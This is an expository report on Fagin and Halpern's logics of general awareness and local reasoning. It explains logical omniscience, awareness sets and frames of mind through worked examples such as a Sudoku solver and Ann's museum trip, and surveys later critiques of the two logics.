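# Explicit and Implicit Belief in Fagin and Halpern's Logics of General Awareness and Local Reasoning

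## Possible worlds, logical omniscience and two kinds of belief

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge, and doxastic logic is the logic of belief. Both extend propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", with a symbol for "the agent knows that" or "the agent believes that". The agent may be a person, a program or a processor in a network. Since Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), most logicians have explained this symbol using possible worlds. An agent believes something when it is true in every world compatible with the agent's information. Agents in this model therefore believe everything that follows logically from their beliefs, which is not true of people.

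In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern set out several logics for agents that are not logically omniscient. This report covers two of them, the logic of general awareness and the logic of local reasoning. Both separate explicit belief, which is what the agent actually holds true, from implicit belief, which is roughly what follows from the agent's beliefs taken together. They do so by quite different means, and they weaken different parts of the agent's reasoning. Understanding these differences requires some familiarity with the standard model.

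### Belief as truth in every accessible world

A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every formula is either true or false. In a poker game, the worlds are the ways the cards could have been dealt, and a player who sees her own hand can rule out most of them. *A Model for Knowledge*, the second chapter of a textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, gives the example of someone who is walking through San Francisco on a sunny day and has no news of the weather in London. It is sunny in San Francisco in every world this person considers possible, but it is sunny in London in only some of them and raining there in others. The walker therefore knows that it is sunny in San Francisco but does not know whether it is sunny in London.

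The formal language starts with primitive propositions, letters such as p and q that stand for basic facts. Longer formulas are built from these with ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and a belief operator. The other connectives are abbreviations. The formula φ ∨ ψ ("or") stands for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and φ ⇒ ψ (material implication) stands for ¬φ ∨ ψ, which is false only where φ is true and ψ is false.

A Kripke model, after the logician Saul Kripke, then has three parts:

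- a nonempty set of worlds, also called states;
- a valuation, which fixes for each world which primitive propositions are true there;
- an accessibility relation, a set of pairs of worlds, where the pair (s, t) belongs to the relation if the agent, at s, counts t as possible.

With several agents, each has its own accessibility relation. The worlds accessible to an agent from s are that agent's doxastic alternatives at s. Truth at a world is defined recursively. The valuation determines which primitive propositions are true at s, ¬φ is true at s when φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true at s when both φ and ψ are. "The agent believes φ" is true at s exactly when φ is true at every world accessible to the agent from s.

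The truth set of a formula is the set of worlds in a model at which the formula is true. The agent believes φ when all its alternatives are in the truth set of φ.

Suppose there are four worlds for the walker: sun in both cities (w1), sun only in San Francisco (w2), sun only in London (w3), and sun in neither (w4). Let p be "it is sunny in San Francisco" and q be "it is sunny in London", and let the alternatives at w1 be w1 and w2. The truth set of p is {w1, w2}, which contains both alternatives, so the walker believes p. The truth set of q is {w1, w3}, which leaves out w2, so the walker does not believe q. The walker does not believe ¬q either, because its truth set, {w2, w4}, leaves out w1.

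Two worlds can have the same valuation and still differ in which worlds are accessible from them, so the agent may believe p at one and not at the other. This lets the model represent beliefs about beliefs, because a formula containing a belief operator has a truth set like any other formula.

A formula is valid when it is true at every world of every model, and satisfiable when it is true at some world of some model. Two formulas are logically equivalent when they are true at the same worlds in every model.

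Possible-worlds models can represent both knowledge and belief. For knowledge, the actual world must always be among the accessible ones, so whatever the agent knows is true. Models of belief drop this requirement, which allows false beliefs. Further conditions on the accessibility relation give the agent insight into its own beliefs. None of these conditions affects the problem of logical omniscience, discussed next.

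### Logical omniscience and its varieties

If the agent believes both p and p ⇒ q, then both formulas are true at every alternative. In any world where both are true, q is true too. So q is true at every alternative, and the agent believes q.

If an agent believes every formula in a set, its alternatives lie inside the truth set of each formula, and so inside the intersection of those truth sets. If φ follows from the set, that intersection lies inside the truth set of φ, so the agent believes φ too. The agent also believes every valid formula, because the truth set of a valid formula is the whole model. This holds whatever the accessibility relation is like, so changing the relation does not avoid the problem. Hintikka noticed the problem and named it logical omniscience.

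Nobody knows all the logical consequences of what they know. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, the textbook that the walker example comes from, point out that a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a winning strategy. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) note that most people who correctly answer whether 97 is prime do so after some reflection, and the longer they take, the less inclined they are to say that they knew it all along.

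Lack of computing power is only one reason for such gaps. People also reason badly, or refuse to accept a consequence that they are able to draw. Some consequences involve concepts they have never met.

Logical omniscience is a harmless idealization for some purposes. An engineer analysing a network may say that a processor "knows" a fact when the fact holds in every global state consistent with the processor's own state. The engineer ascribes this knowledge from outside, so the processor need not compute anything or answer any question. The idealization becomes a problem when the agent has to act on what it believes.

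"Logical omniscience" refers to several properties, and a logic can have some without the others. The strongest, which Fagin and colleagues call full logical omniscience, is that an agent who knows every formula in a set also knows everything that follows from the set. Five narrower forms matter for comparing the two logics.

- Belief in valid formulas: if φ is valid, the agent believes φ. Everyone believes (p ⇒ q) ∨ (q ⇒ p), a tautology that looks false to most people on first meeting it.
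- Closure under material implication: an agent that believes φ and believes φ ⇒ ψ believes ψ. If Ann believes it is Monday, and that the museum is shut if it is Monday, she believes the museum is shut, even while she is on the bus there.
- Closure under valid implication: if the agent believes φ, and φ ⇒ ψ is valid, the agent believes ψ. Whoever believes a single sentence that states all the axioms of a theory believes every one of its theorems.
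- Closure under logical equivalence: if the agent believes φ, and φ and ψ are logically equivalent, the agent believes ψ. To believe "if it rained, the street is wet" is already to believe "if the street is not wet, it did not rain".
- Closure under conjunction: an agent that believes φ and believes ψ believes φ ∧ ψ. An author who believes each sentence of her book believes the one enormous sentence that joins them all.

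The second and third forms are easy to confuse. Closure under material implication applies only when the agent believes the conditional, while closure under valid implication applies whenever the conditional is a logical truth, even if the agent has never considered it.

Some of these forms also follow from others. If an agent believes all valid formulas and its beliefs are closed under material implication, then they are also closed under valid implication, because the agent believes the valid conditional and draws the conclusion from it. Closure under valid implication in turn gives closure under logical equivalence, since equivalent formulas imply each other. The converse requires the further assumption that an agent who believes a conjunction believes both conjuncts. If φ implies ψ, then φ is equivalent to φ ∧ ψ, so an agent that believes φ also believes φ ∧ ψ, and therefore ψ. Closure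 under conjunction does not follow from closure under valid implication, because each step of valid implication starts from a single belief.

### Levesque's explicit and implicit belief

In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Hector Levesque (1984) proposed replacing the single belief operator with two. He argued that the possible-worlds account was a poor fit for what researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that deals with how a program stores and uses information, meant by a "knowledge base". He also wanted an alternative that would be easier to compute with. Implicit belief, written L, keeps the possible-worlds account and describes what is implicit in what the agent believes. Explicit belief, written B, is meant to capture what the agent actively holds true.

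For B, Levesque replaced worlds with situations. A situation may support the truth of a primitive proposition p, its falsity, both, or neither. It is partial if it supports neither for some p, and incoherent if it supports both for some p. A possible world is a situation that supports exactly one of the two for every primitive proposition. A situation supports the truth of ¬φ when it supports the falsity of φ, the truth of a conjunction when it supports the truth of both parts, and the truth of a disjunction when it supports the truth of at least one part.

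An agent explicitly believes φ when every situation it counts as possible supports the truth of φ. It implicitly believes φ when φ is true at every ordinary world compatible with at least one of those situations.

Three things that were impossible in a Kripke model with at least one accessible world are now satisfiable.

An agent may fail to believe p ∨ ¬p explicitly. If one of its situations supports neither p nor ¬p, that situation does not support the disjunction, so B(p ∨ ¬p) is false. The agent still believes the disjunction implicitly, so L(p ∨ ¬p) is true, because either p or ¬p holds at every ordinary world.

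An agent may explicitly believe p and p ⇒ q without explicitly believing q. Suppose the agent has only two situations. The first supports both p and ¬p, but neither q nor ¬q. Because it supports ¬p, it also supports p ⇒ q, which is the formula ¬p ∨ q. The second is an ordinary world where p and q are both true. The agent then believes q implicitly but not explicitly.

An agent may also believe p ∧ ¬p, if all its situations are incoherent about p. This is an odd property to want, and it comes from the same incoherent situations that keep belief from being closed under material implication.

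Explicit belief still follows its own logic. In a review of Halpern's 1986 survey *Reasoning About Knowledge*, which shares its title with the later textbook, William Rapaport describes this logic using relevance logic, a family of logics in which premises must have something to do with the conclusion. On his account, explicit belief in φ implies explicit belief in ψ exactly when φ relevantly entails ψ.

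A formula in conjunctive normal form is a conjunction of clauses, each a disjunction of primitive propositions and negated ones. Believing one such formula implies believing another exactly when every clause of the second includes some clause of the first. So believing p implies believing p ∨ q, but believing p ∧ (¬p ∨ q) does not imply believing q, because the clause q includes neither p nor ¬p ∨ q.

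A program can run this test in polynomial time, which is the computational gain Levesque wanted. The corresponding question in ordinary propositional logic is co-NP-complete, that is, as hard as checking whether an arbitrary formula is a tautology.

An agent can also believe a formula without believing every formula logically equivalent to it. For example, it may believe p without believing p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q), because one of its situations makes q neither true nor false. Reordering a formula makes no difference, however, so an agent that believes p ∧ q also believes q ∧ p.

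In Levesque's logic, say that the agent is aware of a primitive proposition p when it explicitly believes p ∨ ¬p. It then explicitly believes every valid propositional formula whose primitive propositions it is aware of. So the agent misses a tautology only when some situation it considers possible makes one of the formula's primitive propositions neither true nor false, never because it lacks time or skill. The logic covers only a single agent and does not express beliefs about beliefs.

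### The three logics in Fagin and Halpern's paper

Fagin and Halpern's first logic extends Levesque's to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. The journal version, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), calls it the "logic of awareness", and awareness in this logic is awareness of primitive propositions. The logic keeps Levesque's partial states but drops his incoherent ones. As a result, B(p ∧ ¬p) is no longer satisfiable, and belief is again closed under material implication, because a state that supports p can no longer support p ⇒ q by supporting ¬p.

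This removes an oddity, but it also makes the agent a better reasoner. Someone who has every concept in the rules of chess would then know the outcome of perfect play.

The second logic, the logic of general awareness, deals with this by letting awareness apply to whole formulas of any length. Each agent has an awareness set of sentences at each world. The third, the logic of local reasoning, addresses another source of error. It treats an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs, and the clusters may contradict each other. It does this using frames of mind, each of which is a set of worlds that the agent treats as the only possible ones while focusing on certain issues.

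Only the logic of general awareness has awareness sets, and only the logic of local reasoning has frames of mind. A result about one logic does not carry over to the other without a separate argument.

Later authors also distinguish between these logics. Wansing's *A General Possible Worlds Framework for Reasoning about Knowledge and Belief* lists awareness, general awareness and local reasoning as separate model theories alongside Levesque's, and builds a single framework that reproduces each of them. Song (2022) credits Fagin and Halpern with bringing awareness into epistemic logic, and distinguishes a logic of propositional awareness from the logic of general awareness.

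Fagin and Halpern first presented the paper in 1985 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, with the subtitle "Preliminary Report". The full version appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, volume 34, number 1, pages 39 to 76. The issue is dated December 1987, so the bibliography database dblp lists the article as Fagin and Halpern (1987), but most authors, including Fagin and Halpern, cite it as 1988.

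The notation is even more confusing. The journal paper writes B for explicit belief, L for implicit belief and A for awareness, and this report uses the same letters. When there are several agents, a subscript identifies the agent, as in B₁p. The 1995 textbook, which covers both logics in its ninth chapter, uses different letters and the word "knowledge" instead of "belief". Its K stands for implicit belief in the section on awareness but for explicit belief in the section on local reasoning.

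| | Letter here | Textbook, awareness | Textbook, local reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit belief | B | X | K |
| Implicit belief | L | K | D |
| Awareness | A | A | none |

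## General awareness: a list of sentences that filters belief

In the logic of awareness, which extends Levesque's logic, Fagin and Halpern give each agent at every world a set of primitive propositions that it is aware of. When the agent evaluates a formula at a world it considers possible, it uses only the propositions in its set, and any other proposition counts for it as neither true nor false. The model thus gets the effect of Levesque's partial situations, although every world in it is complete.

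A Sudoku puzzle shows how little ignorance this allows. It involves 729 primitive propositions, one for each combination of row, column and digit, such as "the top left cell holds a 7". Let R be the formula that states the rules and the printed clues, and let S be the conjunction of the 81 propositions that make up the only solution. S follows from R by propositional logic alone, so R ⇒ S is a tautology. Anyone who understands the puzzle is aware of all 729 propositions, so she believes every tautology built from them, including R ⇒ S. Once she has read the rules and clues, she also believes R. Her beliefs are closed under material implication, so she then believes S without having to work it out.

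Agents in the logic can also hold beliefs that involve concepts they lack. An agent that believes p also believes p ∨ q, even if it is unaware of q, because a disjunction needs support from only one of its disjuncts.

General awareness is awareness of whole formulas because limits of time and memory apply to sentences, and the same 729 propositions can make up both very easy and very hard ones.

### Awareness structures

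A general awareness structure is a Kripke model that also gives each agent a set of formulas 𝒜(s), called the awareness set, at each world s. These formulas can contain belief and awareness operators. Fagin and Halpern put no restriction on the set, so it may contain φ without ¬φ, both, or neither, and it may be empty. With one agent, the three operators work as follows.

- Aφ is true at s when φ is a member of 𝒜(s).
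- Lφ is true at s when φ is true at every world accessible from s.
- Bφ is true at s when Aφ and Lφ are both true at s.

The third clause makes Bφ ⇔ (Lφ ∧ Aφ) valid. Implicit belief remains logically omniscient, and the awareness set filters it. Checking Lφ means evaluating φ at worlds, whereas checking Aφ means looking for a string of symbols in a list. A sentence on the list need not be believed, since an agent can be aware of "it is raining" and believe the opposite.

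Huang and Kwast's *Awareness, Negation and Logical Omniscience* reproduces these clauses with the conditions that Fagin and Halpern place on the accessibility relation. The relation is serial, so every world has at least one world accessible from it. It is also transitive and Euclidean, which together give the agent correct implicit beliefs about what it does and does not implicitly believe.

Whoever builds the model chooses how to read Aφ. It could mean "the agent is familiar with the propositions in φ", "the agent can figure out whether φ is true", or, for a program that answers queries, "the agent can compute the truth of φ within time T".

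### A model in which word order matters

Take two worlds, s and t, each accessible from itself and from the other. Let p and q be true at both worlds, and r at s only. At both worlds the awareness set contains just two formulas, p ∧ q and r. The table gives the results at s.

| Formula | True at every alternative (L)? | On the list (A)? | Explicitly believed (B)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ∧ q | yes | yes | yes |
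| q ∧ p | yes | no | no |
| p | yes | no | no |
| r | no | yes | no |

B(p ∧ q) is true and B(q ∧ p) is false, although p ∧ q and q ∧ p are true at the same worlds in every model. The only difference is that p ∧ q is on the list and q ∧ p is not. Explicit belief in this logic is therefore not closed under logical equivalence.

In the third row, closure under valid implication fails, since p follows from p ∧ q. The remaining forms of logical omniscience can also fail. If the list contains p and q but not p ∧ q, the agent can believe both conjuncts without believing the conjunction. If it contains p and p ⇒ q but not q, closure under material implication can fail. If it omits p ∨ ¬p, the agent does not believe this tautology.

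A program that works through a conjunction from left to right under a time limit may answer p ∧ q but run out of time on q ∧ p. The example is therefore less perverse than it seems to anyone who treats the two formulas as the same. The economist Schipper gives a more everyday case in the handbook chapter *Awareness* (2014). People who search online usually stop at the first satisfactory result, so what they become aware of depends on the order of the list. Awareness sets can represent this effect if the list is written as a conjunction whose order matters. Schipper adds that nobody had yet worked out an application of this kind.

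If the accessibility relation need not be serial, any set of sentences can be the agent's explicit beliefs. When no world is accessible from s, every formula is trivially true at all the accessible worlds, so the agent implicitly believes everything and explicitly believes exactly the sentences on the list. So no principle about B alone is valid unless it is an instance of a propositional tautology. If the relation is serial, at least one world is accessible from every world, and the agent cannot explicitly believe both φ and ¬φ because no world makes both true.

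### The omniscience that remains

Principles reappear once A may occur in them alongside B. The most important is a version of closure under material implication:

(Bφ ∧ B(φ ⇒ ψ) ∧ Aψ) ⇒ Bψ

To derive it, suppose the three conditions on the left are true at s. Bφ gives Lφ, and B(φ ⇒ ψ) gives L(φ ⇒ ψ). Implicit belief is closed under material implication, so Lψ is true. Lψ and Aψ together give Bψ.

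The derivation doesn't use the agent's awareness of φ or of φ ⇒ ψ, so the stronger formula (Lφ ∧ L(φ ⇒ ψ) ∧ Aψ) ⇒ Bψ is also valid. An agent that implicitly believes φ and φ ⇒ ψ can therefore explicitly believe ψ without being aware of either, provided ψ is on its list.

The other principle is the rule that if φ is valid, then Aφ ⇒ Bφ is valid. A valid φ is true at every world, hence at every alternative, so Lφ is true and the agent needs only awareness of φ to believe it. Similarly, if φ and ψ are logically equivalent, an agent that believes φ and is aware of ψ also believes ψ. In the two-world model, adding q ∧ p to the list is enough to make the agent believe it.

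So the agent believes every valid formula it is aware of, however hard the formula is to prove. Whether this matters depends on how one reads A. If "aware of φ" means "able to work out whether φ is true", the rule is nearly trivial. If it means "has φ in mind", the rule is false of anyone who wonders whether a conjecture is a theorem when it is one. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, gives the example of someone who believes the axioms of second-order arithmetic and is trying to find out whether some sentence is provable from them. She is aware of the sentence, because she is working on it, but she is uncertain whether it is true. If the sentence is a theorem, the logic makes that state impossible.

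General awareness can represent the Sudoku solver as unsure of the solution only if her awareness set omits the propositions she has yet to work out. She already understands "the top left cell holds a 7", so "aware" in that model has to mean something like "has worked out so far" rather than "understands".

### Restrictions on the awareness set

The modeller's chosen reading of awareness may require conditions on the awareness sets. Logicians most often discuss the conditions below, some of which have larger effects than one would expect.

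Awareness is **closed under subformulas** if an agent who is aware of a formula is also aware of all its subformulas, the formulas from which it is built. This condition suits a program that always evaluates the parts of a formula before the formula itself.

The condition brings back closure under material implication. If the agent explicitly believes φ and φ ⇒ ψ, it is aware of φ ⇒ ψ, and therefore of ψ, which is a part of that formula. This satisfies the proviso Aψ in the relativised principle, so the agent explicitly believes ψ. By the same argument, the agent explicitly believes any consequence of its explicit beliefs that occurs as a part of one of them. This is a serious problem in the Sudoku case. The rules mention all 729 propositions, so an agent that believes the rules and the clues is aware of each of the 81 propositions in the solution. Since these all follow from what it believes,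 it explicitly believes the whole solution at once.

This logic therefore cannot combine awareness that is closed under subformulas with explicit belief that is not closed under material implication, though both look reasonable. Closure under subformulas is also wrong if awareness means being able to compute a truth value, because a program can recognise φ ∨ ¬φ as a tautology from its shape without being able to compute whether φ is true. A weaker condition, that an agent aware of a conjunction is aware of both conjuncts, avoids this objection.

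When awareness is generated by primitive propositions, the modeller picks a set of them for each world as the agent's vocabulary, and the agent is aware of exactly the formulas built from that set. Awareness is then closed under subformulas, and the order of conjuncts does not matter, since p ∧ q and q ∧ p have the same vocabulary. As in Levesque's logic, an agent can explicitly believe one formula without explicitly believing an equivalent one that contains a new proposition. An agent unaware of q also cannot explicitly believe p ∨ q, which removes the unwanted belief found in the logic of awareness. Within its vocabulary, the agent is still logically omniscient. Schipper questions even the condition on awareness, since someone who can think about each of a hundred propositions may be unable to think about an enormous formula that connects them all.

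If the agent's awareness set is the same at each world s as at every world accessible from s, then Aφ ⇒ LAφ and ¬Aφ ⇒ L¬Aφ are valid. The agent therefore has a correct implicit belief about whether it is aware of φ. A separate condition makes the agent aware of its own awareness by requiring that whenever φ is in the awareness set, Aφ is too.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Since L comes from a transitive and Euclidean relation, implicit belief is introspective, meaning that Lφ ⇒ LLφ and ¬Lφ ⇒ L¬Lφ are both valid. Explicit belief is not introspective in general, even when the agent is aware of the formulas involved.

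Take two worlds s and t again, each accessible from both, with p true at both. Let 𝒜(s) contain p and Bp, and let 𝒜(t) be empty. At s the agent is aware of p, and p is true at both alternatives, so Bp is true. At t the agent is aware of nothing, so Bp is false. Because t is accessible from s, LBp is false at s, and therefore so is BBp. At s, then, the agent explicitly believes p and is aware of the formula Bp, but does not explicitly believe that it explicitly believes p, because it considers possible a world where it is unaware of p.

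If the agent knows what it is aware of, then (Bφ ∧ ABφ) ⇒ BBφ and (¬Bφ ∧ A¬Bφ) ⇒ B¬Bφ are valid. If awareness is also generated by primitive propositions, the agent is aware of φ exactly when it is aware of ¬Bφ. The awareness operator is then redundant, because the agent is aware of φ exactly when it believes φ or believes that it does not believe φ.

Deciding whether a formula of the logic is valid is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be done with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the formula and is as hard as any problem with that property. The same holds for L alone in the general case. Adding A and B makes the problem no harder because, with unrestricted lists, Aφ behaves like a new primitive proposition that can be true or false at each world independently of everything else. One can replace every Aφ with a new letter and every Bφ with the conjunction of Lφ and that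 letter, then test the result as an ordinary modal formula. This result concerns the difficulty of reasoning about the agent, not the difficulty of the agent's own reasoning.

### Awareness in economics

Economists took up awareness to model people who lack a conception of something, rather than information about it. In Schipper's main example, shares in a firm are worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might lower their value by $20, and the buyer has never thought of it. The buyer knows that an innovation might raise their value by $20, and the owner has never thought of that. The awareness structure has four worlds, one for each combination of lawsuit and innovation, and neither person can rule any of them out. The owner's list contains only formulas about the lawsuit and the buyer's only formulas about the innovation, yet the owner explicitly knows that the buyer is unaware of the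 lawsuit. Economists usually assume that awareness is generated by primitive propositions and that people know what they are aware of, because they want to study unawareness in people who otherwise make no mistakes. Under those assumptions, nobody can explicitly believe "I am unaware of φ", since that belief would require awareness of φ. People do, however, believe that there are things they have never thought of. Halpern and Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (2006) adds quantifiers to general awareness, so that an agent can believe that it is unaware of some formula without believing this of any particular formula. With the quantifiers, validity is no longer decidable. The logic also cannot represent an agent who is unsure whether it is aware of everything. Their *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009) fixes this by letting the language differ from world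 to world.

### What "awareness" means

The most common complaint about general awareness is that "awareness" has no fixed meaning. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, finds four senses in Fagin and Halpern's paper. Being aware of φ may mean being able to entertain the possibility that φ, consciously attending to it, having taken it into account in one's reasoning, or being able to derive φ within a given time. These senses differ, since someone may be able to entertain a proposition for years without attending to it. Elliott thinks the ambiguity is deliberate, and that later writers have mostly made it worse by describing awareness in a sentence or two and then imposing conditions that fit only the first sense.

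Huang and Kwast sort the readings differently, separating awareness by perception from awareness by computation. Within the computational kind, they report a distinction due to the AI researcher Kurt Konolige, an early critic of the logic. Awareness may act as a filter, where the agent computes all the consequences of its beliefs and discards those that are not on the list, or as a "derivator", where the agent never follows a line of reasoning that passes through a sentence missing from the list. The two differ when an intermediate step of an inference is missing from the list. Suppose the agent starts from φ, φ ⇒ ψ and ψ ⇒ χ, and is aware of all of these and of χ, but not of ψ. It believes χ if awareness is a filter, but not if awareness is a derivator, because the reasoning passes through ψ. The clause for B matches the filter.

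Fagin and Halpern left the awareness sets unrestricted on purpose, so that different restrictions could yield different notions of awareness, and Schipper regards this flexibility as the main strength of the approach. I find this a convincing defence of the logic as a modelling tool, but a much less convincing defence of it as an account of why people miss consequences. An unrestricted list can fit any pattern of explicit belief that seriality permits, so it rules out almost nothing. The explanation must come entirely from how the modeller interprets awareness, and that interpretation must be compatible with the principles that hold for every list. One such principle is that agents explicitly believe the valid formulas they are aware of. This holds if being aware of φ means being able to derive it in time T, but not if it means being able to entertain φ.

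According to Schipper, Konolige was among the first to criticise the logic of general awareness for relying on syntax, in *What Awareness Isn't* (1986). Possible worlds were supposed to explain belief by its content, and adding a list of sentences by hand undoes part of that explanation.

Schipper's chapter also contains the best defence of the list, a theorem that the economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini published in 1998. They worked with models in which an agent knows, or is unaware of, sets of worlds, so that wording plays no part. They assumed three things about unawareness:

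- someone unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it;
- nobody knows that she is unaware of a specific E;
- someone unaware of E is unaware of being unaware of it.

If the agent also always knows the set of all worlds, then she is unaware of nothing. Suppose she is unaware of E at some world. By the third assumption, she is unaware of her unawareness of E. By the first, she then does not know that she does not know of this unawareness. But by the second, she does not know of it at any world, so the event that she does not know of it is the set of all worlds, which she always knows. She therefore does know that she does not know of it, which is a contradiction.

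Awareness structures avoid the theorem because two formulas with the same truth set can differ in whether they are on the list. This depends on at least some of the syntax, but there are other ways to avoid the theorem. Elliott disputes its assumptions, and economists have built models without any syntax by using more structure than a single set of worlds.

### Whether implicit belief can come first

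Other objections concern the order of definition. A general awareness structure starts with an accessibility relation and a list of sentences, and an agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is on the list and true in every accessible state. Critics think explicit belief should be the starting point, since people don't form beliefs by first believing every consequence and then discarding most of them. On the sentential view in Konolige's subtitle, "A Sentential View of Implicit and Explicit Belief", an agent's beliefs depend on the sentences it stores and derives.

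Giordani makes the objection precise. Fagin and Halpern, like Levesque, describe implicit belief as what follows from explicit belief, but nothing in the structure guarantees that it does. If a primitive proposition p is missing from the agent's list at s and is true at exactly the worlds accessible from s, the agent implicitly believes p at s, whatever it explicitly believes. This holds even if the list is empty and the agent has no explicit beliefs from which p could follow.

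Inconsistent beliefs are also a problem. Gottlob Frege sincerely held his Law V, a principle about classes that later turned out to be inconsistent. An inconsistent sentence is true at no world, so if the accessibility relation is serial, nobody explicitly believes one. Giordani considers dropping seriality and concludes that Frege still could not have believed Law V. This seems slightly too strong, because without seriality Frege can believe it at a world from which no world is accessible. But there he believes every sentence on his list, including 0 = 1 if he is aware of it, which hardly describes him any better.

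Giordani's own logic starts from a "positive database" of sentences that the agent holds true, and implicit belief is truth at every world where the whole database is true. The logic then defines awareness in terms of belief. The agent is aware of φ if it believes φ, believes ¬φ, or believes that it has settled on neither. An agent can then be aware of a tautology as simple as p ⇒ p and be in doubt about it, which was impossible before. Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, take a similar approach with a belief base, a stored set of sentences. A state is possible for the agent if it satisfies everything in the base, and the agent is aware of the primitive propositions that occur in the base. Both logics thus derive implicit belief and awareness, which had been independent, from a single set of sentences.

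Defenders again answer that the relation and the list are kept separate deliberately, so that the modeller can change one without changing the other. A modeller who wants implicit belief to be the closure of explicit belief can choose the accessible worlds accordingly. Giordani concedes that one could instead stop describing implicit belief as what follows from explicit belief and treat it as, say, the information an outside observer ascribes to the agent. This answers the formal point but not Schipper's worry about the notion in economics, where implicit knowledge that is not explicit would be like Newton saying that he knew the theory of relativity but was unaware of it. Schipper allows that the notion may make more sense where awareness means something other than having the concepts.

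### Being aware of the answer but not of the proof

Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*, criticize the clause for B itself. They work with knowledge, so the actual world is always accessible, and with awareness generated by primitive propositions. They object to the stronger formula derived above, by which an agent explicitly knows a conclusion that it is aware of even if it is unaware of the premises.

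Two students sit a geometry exam that asks, "Is angle x 30 degrees?" The correct answer is yes. The proof uses the theorem that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two remote interior angles, which gives the intermediate step m, that two angles in the figure add up to 60 degrees. Both students implicitly know all the theorems and what the diagram shows, so both implicitly know the answer. Student a is aware of everything in the proof. Student b is unaware of the exterior angle theorem and of m, but is aware of the sentence "x is 30 degrees" because the question contains it. By the clause for B, b explicitly knows that x is 30 degrees, even though b can't work out the answer.

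Kubono and Tojo remedy this by giving explicit knowledge its own, larger set of alternatives. Two worlds are indistinguishable by awareness if the agent has the same awareness set at both and the worlds agree on every proposition in that set. The agent explicitly knows φ when it is aware of φ and φ is true at every world reachable from the actual one by a chain of steps, each to a world that is either accessible or indistinguishable by awareness.

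The exam example has three worlds. At the actual world w, both m and the answer, that x is 30 degrees, are true, and no other world is accessible from w. At v, m is false and the answer is true. At u, the answer is false, and u and v are accessible from each other. Student a is aware of m, so w and v are not linked for a, and a explicitly knows the answer. Student b is unaware of m, the only point on which w and v differ, so for b, w is linked to v, and v to u, where the answer is false. Student b therefore does not explicitly know the answer.

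Under this construction, b can be unaware of something and still know the answer. If the teacher had told both students the answer, u would no longer be accessible from v, and b would know that x is 30 degrees while having no idea why. This seems right, and the original clause cannot distinguish the two cases.

Explicit knowledge in the new logic still implies both implicit knowledge and awareness, but those two together no longer guarantee explicit knowledge. The idea resembles Konolige's derivator, but Kubono and Tojo express it through worlds rather than steps of deduction, so much of the omniscience survives. An agent explicitly knows every valid formula it is aware of, and every consequence it is aware of that follows from a single thing it explicitly knows. Kubono and Tojo say that they are not modelling limited resources, and they set aside the case of a chess player who knows the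 rules but overlooks a checkmate. An agent aware of every primitive proposition explicitly knows whatever it implicitly knows, so the Sudoku solver, who is aware of all 729 of hers, still explicitly knows the solution as soon as she sees the puzzle.

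## Frames of mind: how explicit belief is defined

Ann believes that it is Monday and that the museum is shut if it is Monday, yet she is on the bus to the museum. General awareness has no natural explanation for this. She understands the sentence "the museum is shut" and could derive it in one easy step. A modeller can leave the sentence out of her awareness set, but that only records that she does not explicitly believe it, without explaining why. She probably thought about the date while planning her week and about the opening hours while reading the museum's website, and never thought about the two together.

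The logic of local reasoning can represent Ann this way using only complete and consistent worlds, by letting her hold the two beliefs in separate frames of mind. Beliefs in separate frames may also conflict. In one frame of mind, a politician may believe that a balanced budget is important, and in another that the government must greatly increase its spending. Some physicists work with both quantum theory and general relativity while believing the two may well be incompatible.

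### The clause for explicit belief

In a Kripke model, an agent at a world s has one set of accessible worlds. A local-reasoning structure replaces it with a nonempty collection of sets of worlds, written 𝒞(s), and each set in the collection is a frame of mind. If 𝒞(s) contains T1 and T2, then at s the agent sometimes takes the possible worlds to be exactly those in T1 and sometimes exactly those in T2, depending on the issues it is focusing on. With several agents, each has its own collection at each world. The valuation and the rules for ¬ and ∧ stay as they were, and the clause for explicit belief becomes:

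Bφ is true at s when 𝒞(s) contains at least one frame in which φ is true at every world.

The agent explicitly believes φ when at least one of its frames lies inside the truth set of φ. If the agent has only one frame at every world, the structure is equivalent to a Kripke model.

An agent can explicitly believe something in this sense without having it in mind. Ann explicitly believes that it is Monday even while she is reading about opening hours, because she believes it in one of her frames.

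The clause for explicit belief requires φ to be true throughout at least one frame, so an agent can fail to combine beliefs it holds in different frames. Suppose the clause instead required φ to be true throughout every frame. A formula is true throughout every frame exactly when it is true throughout their union, so explicit belief would be ordinary Kripke belief, with the union as the set of accessible worlds, and the agent would still be logically omniscient. Implicit belief pools the frames, so it needs a separate clause.

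### Ann's two frames

Let p be "it is Monday" and q be "the museum is shut". There are four worlds: w1, where p and q are both true; w2, where only p is true; w3, where only q is true; and w4, where neither is true. Ann has the same two frames of mind at every world, T1 = {w1, w2} and T2 = {w1, w3, w4}. In T1 she is sure that it is Monday and has no view about whether the museum is shut. In T2 she is sure only that if it is Monday, the museum is shut.

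| Formula | Truth set | True throughout T1? | True throughout T2? | Explicitly believed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | w1, w2 | yes | no (w3, w4) | yes |
| p ⇒ q | w1, w3, w4 | no (w2) | yes | yes |
| q | w1, w3 | no (w2) | no (w4) | no |
| p ∧ (p ⇒ q) | w1 | no (w2) | no (w3, w4) | no |
| q ⇒ p | w1, w2, w4 | yes | no (w3) | yes |
| (p ⇒ q) ∧ (q ⇒ p) | w1, w4 | no (w2) | no (w3) | no |

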